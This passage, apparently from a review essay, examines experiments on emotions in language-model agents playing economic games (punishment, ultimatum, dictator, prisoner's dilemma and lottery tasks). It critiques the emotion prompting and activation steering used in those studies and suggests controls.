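The researchers report no arithmetic control for the models, where it would be easy to run and arguably more important. Agents that weren't asked how they felt had to give their choice with "no extra words", while those that were asked wrote two numbers first, and writing almost anything before a choice can change what a language model does. The sample answers in the prompts also differed. Both showed a decision to punish, but the one with ratings gave a valence of −33 before the decision and 24 afterwards, pairing punishment with a bad feeling and then relief.

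An earlier, smaller study makes it less likely that the sample answer created the link between feeling and punishment. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Outraged AI*, used nearly the same game with 54 people and 104 agents. Its sample answer paired punishment with a slightly positive feeling beforehand and a slightly negative one afterwards, on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1. Even so, both people and agents reported more negative and more intense feelings when they punished unfair splits. Qwen 2.5 7B, which rarely punished, stayed closer to neutral than the other four models. But Zhou and colleagues always asked for ratings, so their results can't show whether asking changes the choice.

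### Why emotion seemed to matter more when punishment was expensive

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of unfairness's effect on punishment ran through the reported feeling, a method called mediation analysis. In its simplest form,

$$\text{effect through feeling} = a \times b,$$

where *a* is the change in valence when the split becomes fairer, and *b* is the change in the chance of punishing when valence rises, with the fairness of the split held constant. In people, *a* was 0.341 and *b* was −0.082 at an average price, with valence and fairness measured in standard deviations. The product is −0.028. So when a split was one standard deviation fairer, the improvement in people's feelings accounted for a fall of 2.8 percentage points in punishment.

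The researchers let *b* vary with the price. The table shows the size of that fall in percentage points.

| | Low price | Average price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 3.9 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

As punishment became more expensive, emotion had less effect on people's decisions and more on those of the two reasoning models. In the researchers' explanation, cost restrains people even when they are upset, whereas the reasoning models follow a rule against unfairness, and emotion decides the matter when the price is high.

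A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models' choices varied too little at low prices for their ratings to predict much. When punishment was free, o3-mini punished at least 99% of the time at both 16:14 and 20:10. At the highest price, it punished 35% of the time at 16:14 and 82% at 20:10, so its ratings and choices could correlate much more strongly. A feeling could therefore seem more influential at high prices even if its role had not changed.

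The order of events also differed. People rated their feelings before they learned the price. The agents received the split and the price together in the prompt and only then rated how they felt on seeing the split, so the price could affect the rating. It clearly did in DeepSeek-V3, where valence fell as the price rose, while people's valence barely changed with the price.

Reasoning models can also mix the emotion rating and the decision in their chain of thought. Suppose o3-mini works out that $9 is too much to pay over a 16:14 split and decides to accept. It would then probably give a mild rating, since strong anger followed by acceptance looks inconsistent. The decision would therefore shape the rating, even though the rating comes first in the answer.

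Some of the figures support this. In o3-mini, a split one standard deviation fairer reduced punishment by 8.1 percentage points, 7.8 of them through its effect on the rating. In people, only 2.8 of 14.6 points came through the rating. Once you know o3-mini's rating, also knowing the split barely helps you predict its choice. We would expect this if the rating summarised a decision o3-mini had already made, but not if it reported a passing feeling.

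Running each trial as two calls to the model would fix the order. The first call would show the split and ask for the feeling, and the second would add the price and ask for the choice. If the reversal still appeared after that change, and in a comparison that allowed for the lack of variation at low prices, it would be much stronger evidence of a real difference from people.

### A feeling or a number to agree with

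Liu and colleagues argue that their causal test rules out a link between emotion and choice merely inherited from the training text, and that the models' decisions may come from "an intermediate emotional state". The test shows only that asking the questions changed the choices. We would expect the same result from a model that had learned from its training text that people who describe themselves as upset tend to punish, because punishment becomes the more likely continuation once the agent has written a valence of −60.

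On that account, the rating still affects the choice, but as text in the prompt. A state that guides the choice would instead form when the model processes the description of the split, and it would influence both the rating and the decision even if the rating never appeared in the prompt.

An experimenter could test whether the agent's choice depends on the number it wrote by changing that number. Suppose an agent rates its feeling as −60 and the program replaces this with 20 before asking for the choice. If punishment drops sharply, the agent is mostly following the written number. If punishment hardly changes, something else is driving the choice, perhaps an emotional state or a rule against unfair splits.

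Repeating one prompt many times would also help, at least with an ordinary chat model. Before the model writes anything, its internal activity is essentially the same in every run, so differences between ratings come from random sampling. If the runs with worse ratings also contain more punishment, the written rating must be causing the increase. A person's mood, however, could change between trials and affect both the rating and the choice. With a reasoning model, the experimenter would also have to keep the written reasoning the same.

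Another test would have the agent rate something other than its feelings, such as how fair the split is or how much it would mind paying to punish. If rating fairness raised punishment as much as rating feelings did, the effect would not be specific to emotion. If rating the price lowered punishment, the component would mainly be directing the model to whatever the question mentions. None of these tests could show that a state inside the model is emotional. To show that, researchers would have to change the model's internal activity while keeping the text the same.

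All four models in *Outraged AI* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond less. Saim and Jiang, in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. Models judged the behaviour more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The added emotion reversed up to 20% of judgments, but more capable models were less susceptible. Because the experiment supplied the emotion instead of asking the models to report one, it is only indirect evidence about self-reports.

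People and agents may differ more clearly in how long the effect lasts. People kept punishing more after the questions stopped, possibly because some of the feeling remained. If the program deletes an agent's ratings and any other text written in response to the questions, the model receives the same prompt it would have received if the agent had never been asked.

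## Assigning an emotion in bargaining and cooperation games

Liu and colleagues asked their agents how they felt. An experimenter can instead write the emotion into the prompt, a method known as emotion prompting. This makes cause and effect easier to separate, because the experimenter, rather than the events of the game, determines which agents are angry. But the agent may simply act out the emotion word in its prompt.

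The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2024 and used models that are now old. *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (Mozikov, Severin et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four games. Later that year, *EAI* (Mozikov, Severin et al., 2024) extended the tests to 11 models, five languages and a public goods game.

### Five emotions and three kinds of cause

Each agent had an assigned emotion (anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness) or none. The simplest prompt gave no reason for the emotion: "Also, now you are angry, which can affect your choices." A second version attributed the emotion to the other player, and a third attributed it to something unrelated.

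| | Caused by the other player | Caused by something else |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | The other player plagiarised your ideas | A different colleague plagiarised them |
| Disgust | The other player stinks and looks dirty | You touched something slimy |
| Fear | You saw the other player shout at someone | A dog barked at you |
| Happiness | The other player finished a project you care about | You walked in a sunny park |
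| Sadness | The other player made you sad | You broke up with your partner |

Every version of the prompt adds that the emotion can affect the agent's choices. A model might change its offer just because of this strong hint.

The agents played the dictator game, both roles of the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, the players earn money only if they choose the same option. One option pays the first player $10 and the second $7, and the other reverses the amounts.

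### Emotional alignment

Mozikov and colleagues asked whether an emotion moves an agent's choice in the same direction as it moves people's, regardless of the size of the change. They call this match emotional alignment. If sadness makes people give more, an agent assigned sadness should give more than the same agent without an emotion.

The direction of each emotion's effect in humans came from published experiments, most of which put people in a mood by means unrelated to the other player, such as a film. In those experiments, happy people gave less in the dictator game and sad people gave more. In the ultimatum game, angry people made fairer offers but rejected more of the offers they received, and frightened proposers offered more.

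The table gives GPT-3.5's averages over five runs in *EAI*, as percentages. The brackets show the direction of the emotion's effect on people in the experiments that the earlier paper reviews.

| | Given as dictator | Offered as proposer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 36.7 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Anger | 22.1 (people: up) | 18.2 (up) | 0.1 (down) |
| Disgust | 27.2 (no clear evidence) | 28.0 (no clear evidence) | 5.4 (depends on the cause) |
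| Fear | 32.3 (up) | 37.0 (up) | 24.2 (no change) |
| Happiness | 39.6 (down) | 37.4 (down) | 62.2 (up) |
| Sadness | 33.9 (up) | 37.3 (up) | 14.9 (down) |

GPT-3.5 matched people best as a responder, where anger, happiness and sadness all shifted its decisions in the same direction as they shift human ones. But its angry agents rejected almost every offer, including ones that would have given them nearly all the money. Asking them to reason step by step first made them accept some of the favourable offers, though still far fewer than one would expect.

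As a proposer, GPT-3.5 matched people on fear and sadness but not on anger or happiness. As a dictator, it changed its gift in the wrong direction under all four emotions, but Mozikov and colleagues count fear and sadness as matches there too. Their summary appears to rest on the first of the five runs, in which GPT-3.5 gave 33.3% with no emotion, 36.9% when afraid and 33.6% when sad. In each of the other four runs, both emotions lowered the gift. The claim that GPT-3.5 responds to emotions as people do in bargaining therefore holds for accepting and rejecting offers, but only partly for making them.

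The assigned emotion had little effect on GPT-4's choices. The model split the money almost equally as dictator and proposer, and as a responder it accepted favourable offers whatever the emotion. Anger had the strongest effect. When assigned anger, GPT-4 gave less as a dictator unless the cause of the anger was unrelated to the recipient, and this effect disappeared when the model reasoned step by step first.

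The wider set of models does not look any more human. The English results in *EAI* allow 110 comparisons with people, covering 11 models, five emotions and two kinds of offer. The models' offers moved in the same direction as people's in 44 of these, which is no better than chance. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, matched people in seven of its ten comparisons, GPT-3.5 in six and GPT-4 in none.

### Why the cause matters

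Disgust shows most clearly why an experimenter has to specify what caused an emotion. *EAI* cites Moretti and di Pellegrino as finding that disgust at the opponent lowers ultimatum offers, while disgust from another source does not. The earlier paper at one point describes the same experiment as showing more rejections, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also cites it for rejections, so the finding probably concerns responders rather than proposers. Either way, people treat someone worse when that person disgusts them, and unrelated disgust makes little difference. An experiment by Bonini and colleagues suggests that unrelated disgust can even make people more generous.

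This makes sense if an emotion aimed at a person includes a judgement about that person. Someone who is angry with you has a reason to give you less. If they are angry about a parking ticket instead, the bad mood may still affect how they behave, but it doesn't give them that reason.

GPT-3.5 also distinguished between emotions caused by the other player and emotions caused by something else. As a dictator, it gave less when the recipient had plagiarised its ideas and more when another colleague had. The second effect fits the finding that unrelated anger leads people to make fairer offers. As a proposer, it offered less to someone who smelled bad and more after touching something slimy.

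The averages in the table combine all three kinds of cause, so they understate how closely GPT-3.5's response to anger matched people's. A fairer test would compare people only with the agents whose emotion had an unrelated cause, because most of the human experiments used such causes. The results for emotions caused by the recipient are better treated as predictions, at least in the dictator game, where the human experiments that Mozikov and colleagues cite did not test such emotions.

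Anger with no stated cause lowered GPT-3.5's gifts, just as anger at the recipient did, so a prompt that only names the emotion is not a neutral middle case. GPT-3.5 seems to respond to "You are angry" as though it meant "you are angry with the person in front of you", perhaps because the prompt mentions nobody else.

These prompts also mix emotion with information. An agent that reads about the plagiarism learns that the other player is dishonest, and even a calm agent might give less to a dishonest person. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could describe the same plagiarism but add that the agent feels calm about it. If the gift falls as much as it does with the original prompt, the anger had no effect on it.

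### Emotion and a selfish goal in the same prompt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played against scripted opponents that always cooperated, always defected, alternated, copied the agent's last move, or defected permanently once the agent had defected. Anger made the agents defect more in almost every condition, especially when the other player had caused the anger. This agrees with a human experiment in which anger at a partner reduced cooperation. Fear and sadness usually increased defection too, but made the agents more cooperative against the alternating opponent.

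The effect of happiness is unclear. *EAI* reports that happiness consistently raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also that cooperation sometimes fell unexpectedly under positive emotion. The human benchmark is also unclear, because *EAI* cites an experiment by Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen as evidence that happy people cooperate more, while the earlier paper cites it for the opposite claim. At least one of these readings must be wrong, and an agent's score for emotional alignment depends on which one is used.

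In the battle of the sexes, people usually take turns. Without an assigned emotion, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even against an opponent that alternated. When assigned anger or fear, it began to take turns by the third round. This brought its play closer to what people usually do. However, Mozikov and colleagues knew of no experiment on how anger or fear affects people in this game, so the change does not count as emotional alignment.

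In the public goods game, agents played with cooperators, free riders, or a mixture in the proportions found among people. Mozikov and colleagues then classified each agent by its contributions. The commercial models tended to free ride, particularly when angry or disgusted. OpenChat-7B, a small open model, cooperated most, though it and Llama 2 70B often followed no clear strategy. *Incidental Emotions and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game* also reported that disgust lowered people's contributions. But happiness lowered them too, so an agent that gives more when happy does not behave as those participants did.

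Another problem is that the prompts for the two cooperation games give the agent a selfish goal. The prisoner's dilemma prompt tells it to think about how to get the highest possible score, and the public goods prompt tells it to maximise its tokens. Huynh and colleagues found that such instructions can greatly reduce cooperation on their own. The experiments therefore measure how an emotion affects an agent that already has this goal. An emotion that makes people more generous may have little effect on such an agent, and one that makes them less generous can hardly lower contributions that are already near zero.

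### Changing the language

Translating the game sometimes changed behaviour more than any emotion did. As a dictator, GPT-4o gave 13% of the money in English and 42% in Russian. Command R+, a multilingual model, gave about half in English and 4% in Chinese. By comparison, the largest effect of an emotion on GPT-3.5's average gift in English was about 15 percentage points.

Emotional alignment also changed with language. On offers, GigaChat, whose main training language is Russian, matched the direction of the human response in three of its ten comparisons in English and seven in Russian. GPT-3.5 matched it in six in English and four in Russian. Mozikov and colleagues conclude that a model responds to emotions more like people do in the language that dominated its training, and the results for these two models fit that explanation.

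However, Mozikov and colleagues compared the results in every language with the same directions of effect from human experiments. Russian speakers may respond to sadness or anger differently from the participants in those experiments, so a closer match in Russian does not show that the model simulates Russians better.

### What newer experiments add

Anger still has an extreme effect. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had agents based on five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, haggle over 350 real products. They assigned an emotion separately to the buyer and the seller. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so at most 50% could end in a deal without breaking the rules. Negotiations that ended in neither a deal nor a rejection ran out of turns.

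| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal (%) | Buyer rejected (%) | Average discount (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4 | 87.2 | – |
| Fear | 3.5 | 54.9 | 17.4 |
| Sadness | 6.4 | 59.1 | 10.0 |
| Surprise | 13.1 | 55.7 | 8.0 |
| None | 15.3 | 56.9 | 8.6 |
| Happiness | 28.9 | 30.3 | 10.1 |

Angry buyers made a deal less than 1% of the time with every model, rejecting offers even though sellers lowered their prices fastest for them. The prompts also told agents how to express each emotion, for example by responding firmly when angry, but leaving only the emotion label hardly changed the deal rates. Fearful buyers got larger discounts than happy ones. Fear isn't necessarily a good bargaining tactic, though, because fearful buyers completed so few deals that the discount may reflect only the cheapest offers.

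Luca and colleagues had no human comparison group. Angry people reject more ultimatum offers, so the agents' behavior changed in a plausible direction, but it is hard to believe that angry shoppers would almost never buy anything. The agents would still pass a test that checked only the direction of the effect.

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* offers a better measure. For each decision, let $y_0$ be the agent's choice without an emotion, $y_e$ its choice with one, and $R$ the range of possible choices. Let $d$ be 1 if the emotion should raise the choice according to human research, −1 if it should lower it, and 0 if neither. Then

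$$\text{total shift} = \text{average of } \frac{|y_e-y_0|}{R}, \qquad \text{aligned shift} = \text{average of } \frac{d\,(y_e-y_0)}{R}.$$

The total shift measures how far an emotion moves an agent's choices in any direction. In the aligned shift, changes in the same direction as in humans count as positive and changes in the opposite direction count as negative, so they cancel out. If an emotion pushes an agent about equally in both directions, the total shift is large and the aligned shift is near zero.

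Most of the 23 small models tested were like this. Their emotions came from activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity while it runs, so the prompt contained no emotion word for the agent to act out. When Llama 3.2 1B reasoned step by step, emotions moved its choices by an average of 39% of the range, but the aligned shift was only 6%. Results were best for ultimatum responders, where Zamba2 2.7B had a total shift of 48% and an aligned shift of 34%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's aligned shift reached 11%.

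The experiment also added a random direction as a control, which the 2024 studies lacked. This moved choices about as far as adding an emotional direction in all 23 models, but with almost no aligned shift. Most of the movement therefore came from the disturbance itself, and only a small part was specific to emotion. Emotion prompting needs a similar control. An experimenter could tell the agent that it is wearing a blue shirt, "which can affect your choices", and measure how much its offers change.

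In *Sparks of Rationality*, ultimatum responders also matched human behavior most clearly. Qwen3, a newer open model, rejected more unfair offers when assigned sadness or disgust, as people do. GPT-3.5 likewise performed better as a responder. This may be because a responder has only two choices and rejecting an unfair offer is an obvious way to express a bad feeling, while a proposer has no equally obvious way to express sadness.

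For cooperation, the closest test of recent frontier models varied the partner's emotions rather than the agent's. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the models received a picture of the partner's face, without a caption, after each round. Cooperative partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the agent, while competitive partners did the reverse. So a smile could be friendly or hostile, depending on what had just happened.

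Older models cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners who showed cooperative emotions and 43.6% with those who showed competitive ones. Across the newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), the partner's emotion had no significant overall effect, though it had a small one in Gemini 3. Their explanations often mentioned the partner's face but then relied on what the partner had done.

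Facial expressions had little effect on people's cooperation either, so this result does not make the newer models less human. Expressions explained only about 1.5% of the variation in people's cooperation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.1% for GPT-5.2. An experiment with 180 games per model would usually miss an effect that small. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, was much more sensitive to faces than people were, at 11.4%.

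Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 cooperation games with assigned emotions on frontier models from 2026, so we don't know whether GPT-5.2 would defect as readily as GPT-3.5 when assigned anger, or whether the partner's record would influence its choices more than the assigned emotion.

### Feelings about cooperation need a target

These results suggest a weakness in Cross and colleagues' emotion reflection, whose question doesn't specify whom the feeling is about. If the answer is "frustrated", the model has to infer who caused the frustration. GPT-3.5 treated anger with no stated cause much like anger at the other player.

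The target of an emotion matters in a public goods game because a contribution benefits everyone in the group. Suppose Ana has contributed all her points and Ben has contributed nothing. An agent that is angry at no one in particular may contribute less, which hurts Ana as much as Ben. An agent that is angry with Ben and grateful to Ana has a reason to vote Ben out and keep contributing. The component that assigns emotions could produce these separate feelings if it identified how the agent feels about each player and what that player did to cause the feeling.

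The target of anger can also change during a game. In the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, players joined a new group after every round, so anger at the last group's free rider had nothing to do with the new partners. If people's anger works there as it does in bargaining, they should treat the free rider worse but not punish their new partners. To test an agent for this pattern, an experimenter could give it the same angry memory before two games, one with the person who caused the anger and one with a stranger. If the agent contributes equally little in both, the emotional component is producing a general bad mood rather than a feeling about someone's failure to cooperate.

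## Risk aversion under induced fear and anger

Cross and colleagues wanted their emotion component to capture risk aversion, among other things. Risk aversion is hard to study in a public goods game because players aren't told the odds that the others will contribute. Lotteries are simpler because the odds are known and there is no partner to fear.

Fear and anger are a useful pair for such tests because they affect people's choices differently, even though both are unpleasant and intense and so score similarly on valence and arousal. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fear moves people towards safe options and anger towards risky ones. Later meta-analyses broadly agree, though the effects vary between tasks. An emotion component that records only valence and arousal would therefore miss the difference that matters most for risk.

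### Measuring risk aversion

Suppose someone offers you a choice between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average, but you might still prefer the $5. Economists often explain this by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. The power utility function expresses the idea:

$$u(x) = x^{\rho}$$

Here *x* is an amount of money and ρ (rho) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. If ρ is 1, every dollar counts equally and the person maximises the average payoff. The lower ρ is, the more risk-averse the person.

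| ρ | Value of a sure $5 | Value of a 10% chance of $100 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 10.00 | Gamble |
| 0.8 | 3.62 | 3.98 | Gamble, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.00 | Sure $5 |

The two options have equal utility when 0.1 × 100^ρ = 5^ρ, which gives ρ = ln 10 ÷ ln 20, or about 0.77. At lower values of ρ, the sure amount has the higher utility.

People also treat stated probabilities as if they were higher or lower than they are. The Prelec weighting function turns a probability *p* into the weight it receives in the decision:

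$$w(p) = \exp\left[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right]$$

If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. Lowering α to 0.65 makes a 10% chance count as 18% and a 90% chance as 79%, so long shots look better than they are and near-certainties look worse. Raising β above 1 lowers every weight. With β = 2 and α = 1, a 10% chance counts as 1%, and the gamble on $100 is worth only $1 even to someone whose ρ is 1.

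Choices also vary from one occasion to the next, which the logistic choice rule allows for. For a gamble on a prize *G* against a sure amount *S*,

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau\,\Delta U + b)}}, \qquad \Delta U = w(p)\,u(G) - u(S).$$

τ (tau) sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value, and *b* is a fixed leaning towards or away from gambling. In the example with ρ = 1 and undistorted probabilities, ΔU is 5. If τ is 0.5 and *b* is 0, the person gambles 92% of the time. If *b* falls to −5, the rate drops to 8%, although the person values the two options as before.

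An agent that stops gambling under induced fear could value extra money less, give less weight to its chances of winning, or have a general bias against gambles. An experiment that only counts refusals can't distinguish these explanations.

### Fear written into the prompt

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) fitted these formulas to several open models in *Sparks of Rationality*, concentrating on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They first checked whether the models' preferences were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Models were more consistent when reasoning was switched on. Some of the tests included an instruction to maximise money, so part of that consistency may just come from following instructions.

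In the lottery test, the model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's average payoff ranged from 15% below to 15% above the sure sum. With no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from refusing to gambling at about the point where the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure sum. Its fitted ρ was close to 1, and it weighted the probabilities almost exactly as stated. With reasoning switched off, models' choices often barely depended on the payoffs, so there was no real attitude to risk to measure.

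People don't consistently maximise average payoffs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) describes how people tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $5. These preferences reverse for losses. A reasoning model without emotion is therefore a poor stand-in for a human gambler, and an emotional component could improve it.

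Tak and colleagues induced fear by telling the model to pretend to be a frightened human and to express feelings such as being unsafe. Gambling fell almost to zero across the whole test. Prompted anger led the model to accept more gambles, including some that paid less on average than the sure sum. Both shifts are in the same direction as in humans, but asking for only mild fear still left gambling near zero.

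The lotteries alone don't prove that this reaction is extreme, because no gamble had an expected payoff more than 15% above the sure sum. Under the power utility function, an agent with a ρ of 0.7 that didn't distort probabilities would also refuse all of them. Two other results are stronger evidence. Under prompted fear, the model gave little weight even to high probabilities. It also rejected every coin flip with a possible loss, including a chance to win $14 or lose $5.

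The model's written reasoning suggests why the amounts stopped mattering. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It noted that it should be in a fearful state, wrote "Fear makes people want security", and took the $100. It was applying a general theory about frightened people that doesn't specify how much extra money would persuade them to wait.

### How researchers find a direction for an emotion

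Activation steering avoids putting the emotion in the prompt. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher adds a second list, the steering direction, to these numbers while the model runs:

$$h' = h + s\,v$$

Here *h* is the original list, *v* is the direction and *s* is the strength. The hard part is finding a *v* that stands only for fear.

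Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. For fear, this leaves what distinguishes stories about fear from stories about other emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity found in neutral text, which might otherwise have affected the result.

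To check that the directions reflect meaning and not just emotional vocabulary, researchers gave the model a sentence about taking a painkiller and varied only the dose. The emotion readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

They then tested whether the directions affect choices. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities had started out equally popular, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Steering with emotions also affected how often the model behaved unsafely. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.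 The preference test involved no gambles, so it didn't test whether "afraid" would make Claude risk-averse.

Researchers can find directions for character traits in a similar way. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen 2.5-7B answer moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic and again under instructions not to be. They used the average difference in activations as the altruism direction. Adding it in the dictator game raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting it made the model only slightly more selfish, and subtracting more of it raised the gifts again. Subtracting a fear direction may therefore not produce courage.

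Steering along a direction can also change a model's explanations more than its actions. Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. Its explanations sounded more forgiving, but it sent less money, often around $30, to rebuild confidence cautiously.

A model's representation of risk as a concept can also differ from what drives its risky choices. Zhu and colleagues first built a direction for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by contrasting words about risk with words about safety. Steering with it hardly changed the model's choices between gambles. They then had the model make 3,000 such choices, pairing each chosen gamble with a new random one so that the gambles it preferred came up more often. They used regression to find which activations predicted those preferences, which gave them a second direction. Steering with this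 one made the model take clearly more or fewer risks. A fear direction taken from emotional writing could likewise represent fear without much affecting how the model handles risk.

### Steered fear is milder and less reliable

Tak and colleagues derived a fear direction from texts labelled by emotion and added it at two layers of Qwen3-4B. As they increased its strength, ρ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to 0.8. The agent gambled less overall, but it still gambled more when the odds were better, as a frightened person might.

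At a ρ of 0.8, the agent would still narrowly choose the 10% chance of $100 over the sure $5. But steered fear also led the agent to underweight small and moderate probabilities. If it treated the 10% as less than about 9%, it would take the $5. The two distortions together could therefore change a choice that the fall in ρ alone would not.

The shifts from steering were smaller than those from prompting and were not consistent across tasks and models. In Olmo3-7B, another open reasoning model, prompting sometimes gave the clearer pattern. Strong steering also made Qwen3-4B less responsive to payoffs. A sample of heavily steered reasoning from Qwen3-8B included the words "I'm shaking", drifted from the question, and turned to which option was worse. Some of the apparent caution under steering could just reflect confused reasoning.

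That possibility is hard to dismiss because, in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steering with random directions moved choices about as far as steering with emotional ones. In the same paper, Lin, Du and colleagues also checked whether steering produced the intended emotion by asking Qwen2.5 models what they felt. They tested 88 layers, steering one at a time. At a strength of 1, anger was the most likely answer for 20 layers and fear for none. Even at a strength of 40, fear was the most likely answer for only 7. The game experiments used strengths of 1.5 or less, though on many layers at once, so the "fearful" agents may have had little fear induced in them.

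Reasoning seems to make emotion more influential. When Tak and colleagues steered only the written reasoning and left the final answer alone, choices shifted about as much as when they steered both. Lin and colleagues found that steering moved choices further with step-by-step reasoning in 18 of 23 models. An agent's strategic component may therefore not cancel its emotional one, because reasoning that makes the agent better at calculating payoffs may also give an emotion more text through which to affect the choice.

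### Losses, unknown odds and social norms

Most people dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it. Tak and colleagues measured this loss aversion with coin flips that won *G* dollars or lost *L*, each between $5 and $14. They fitted

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_G G+\beta_L L)}}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\beta_L}{\beta_G}.$$

The ratio λ (lambda) is how many dollars of possible gain it takes to offset each extra dollar of possible loss. Without emotion, Qwen3-4B had a λ of about 1, so it showed almost no loss aversion. Steered fear raised λ to about 1.5, so it took an extra $15 of possible gain to offset an extra $10 of possible loss. Fear cues raise λ in people too. Prompted fear at medium strength gave no usable estimate because the agent rejected every flip, so its choices didn't show how it traded gains against losses.

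The researchers also tested ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. The model chose between drawing from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and drawing from one with an unknown mix. A red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. Sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. Steering Qwen3-4B towards sadness also made it less averse, but prompting it to be sad made it more averse.

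This result may be more relevant to social games than the lottery results are, because a stranger's intentions are more like the unknown urn than the known one. Many of the agents in the cooperation games were more trusting than people, whereas these models should be very reluctant to trust anyone if their attitudes toward urns carried over to partners. The comparison is loose because the agents mostly ran on different models, but it is a reason not to predict an agent's behaviour with partners from its behaviour with lotteries.

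Some of the emotional effects started from a baseline that already differed from human behavior. People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, but at baseline Qwen3-4B would sell small household items for an average of $5.17 and pay $7.89 for them. Inducing emotion did not reliably correct this.

The paper's later tasks concern social norms. Sadness made Qwen3-4B give more in the dictator game, and anger made it recommend harsher punishment for negligence and other wrongdoing, as in people. Disgust made it condemn bad behaviour more strongly on moral grounds. Angry people allocate less to welfare recipients, but steering the model toward anger made it allocate more. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may mix anger at a person with moral outrage, which could lead the model to favour someone in need.

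The paper tests fear only with lotteries and uses other emotions in its social tasks, so the results don't show whether a frightened agent would stop cooperating.

### Emotion when the odds must be learned

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn the odds from experience. They start with $2,000 and draw 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. A player's score is the number of draws from the $50 decks minus the number from the $100 decks.

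Ho, Zhu and colleagues used the task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* Each model first imagined a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion, and kept that scene in its context while it played. The main tests used four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Each model ran in three kinds of agent, which differed in whether they wrote out their reasons and kept notes on strategy.

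Emotion had no significant effect on average. In the human experiment that inspired the study, happy people had moved to the good decks sooner.

Anger affected behavior in a few combinations of model and agent. Among GPT-oss-20b runs that drew mostly from bad decks in the first 20 rounds, those with induced anger improved less over the next 20. The same pattern was weak in Qwen3-4B and not significant in any other model. In the simplest agent, which only read a record of past results, anger made the two Qwen models try fewer decks early on. It also made Qwen2.5-7B reach its first run of three identical choices about 11 rounds earlier. GPT-oss-20b, by contrast, took longer to settle in the same agent. None of these effects consistently changed how well the agents chose afterwards.

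With four models, three agents and several measures, a few results are likely to be significant by chance. Qwen2.5-7B settled 11 rounds sooner when angry, which is probably too large a difference to be due to chance, but the pattern across models gives little reason to expect the same effect in others. Each condition had only 18 runs, enough to detect large effects reliably but not moderate ones, so the null result rules out a large average effect but not a smaller one.

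It also does not contradict the lottery results. The imagined scene came only once, before a long series of wins and losses, and the agent was not told to act on it. The score also mixes learning with attitudes to risk, because an agent can avoid the bad decks either by working out that they lose money or by disliking large penalties. A cleaner measure would be the agent's choices between the two good decks, because one has frequent small losses and the other has rare large ones.

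### A bad draw or a bad partner

A person who hesitates to trust a stranger may dislike risk or being cheated. Lotteries measure only the dislike of risk. The trust game can show how the two differ if the sender must send either all $10 or nothing. If the sender sends the $10, the recipient gets $30 and either returns half or keeps everything, so the sender ends up with $15 or nothing.

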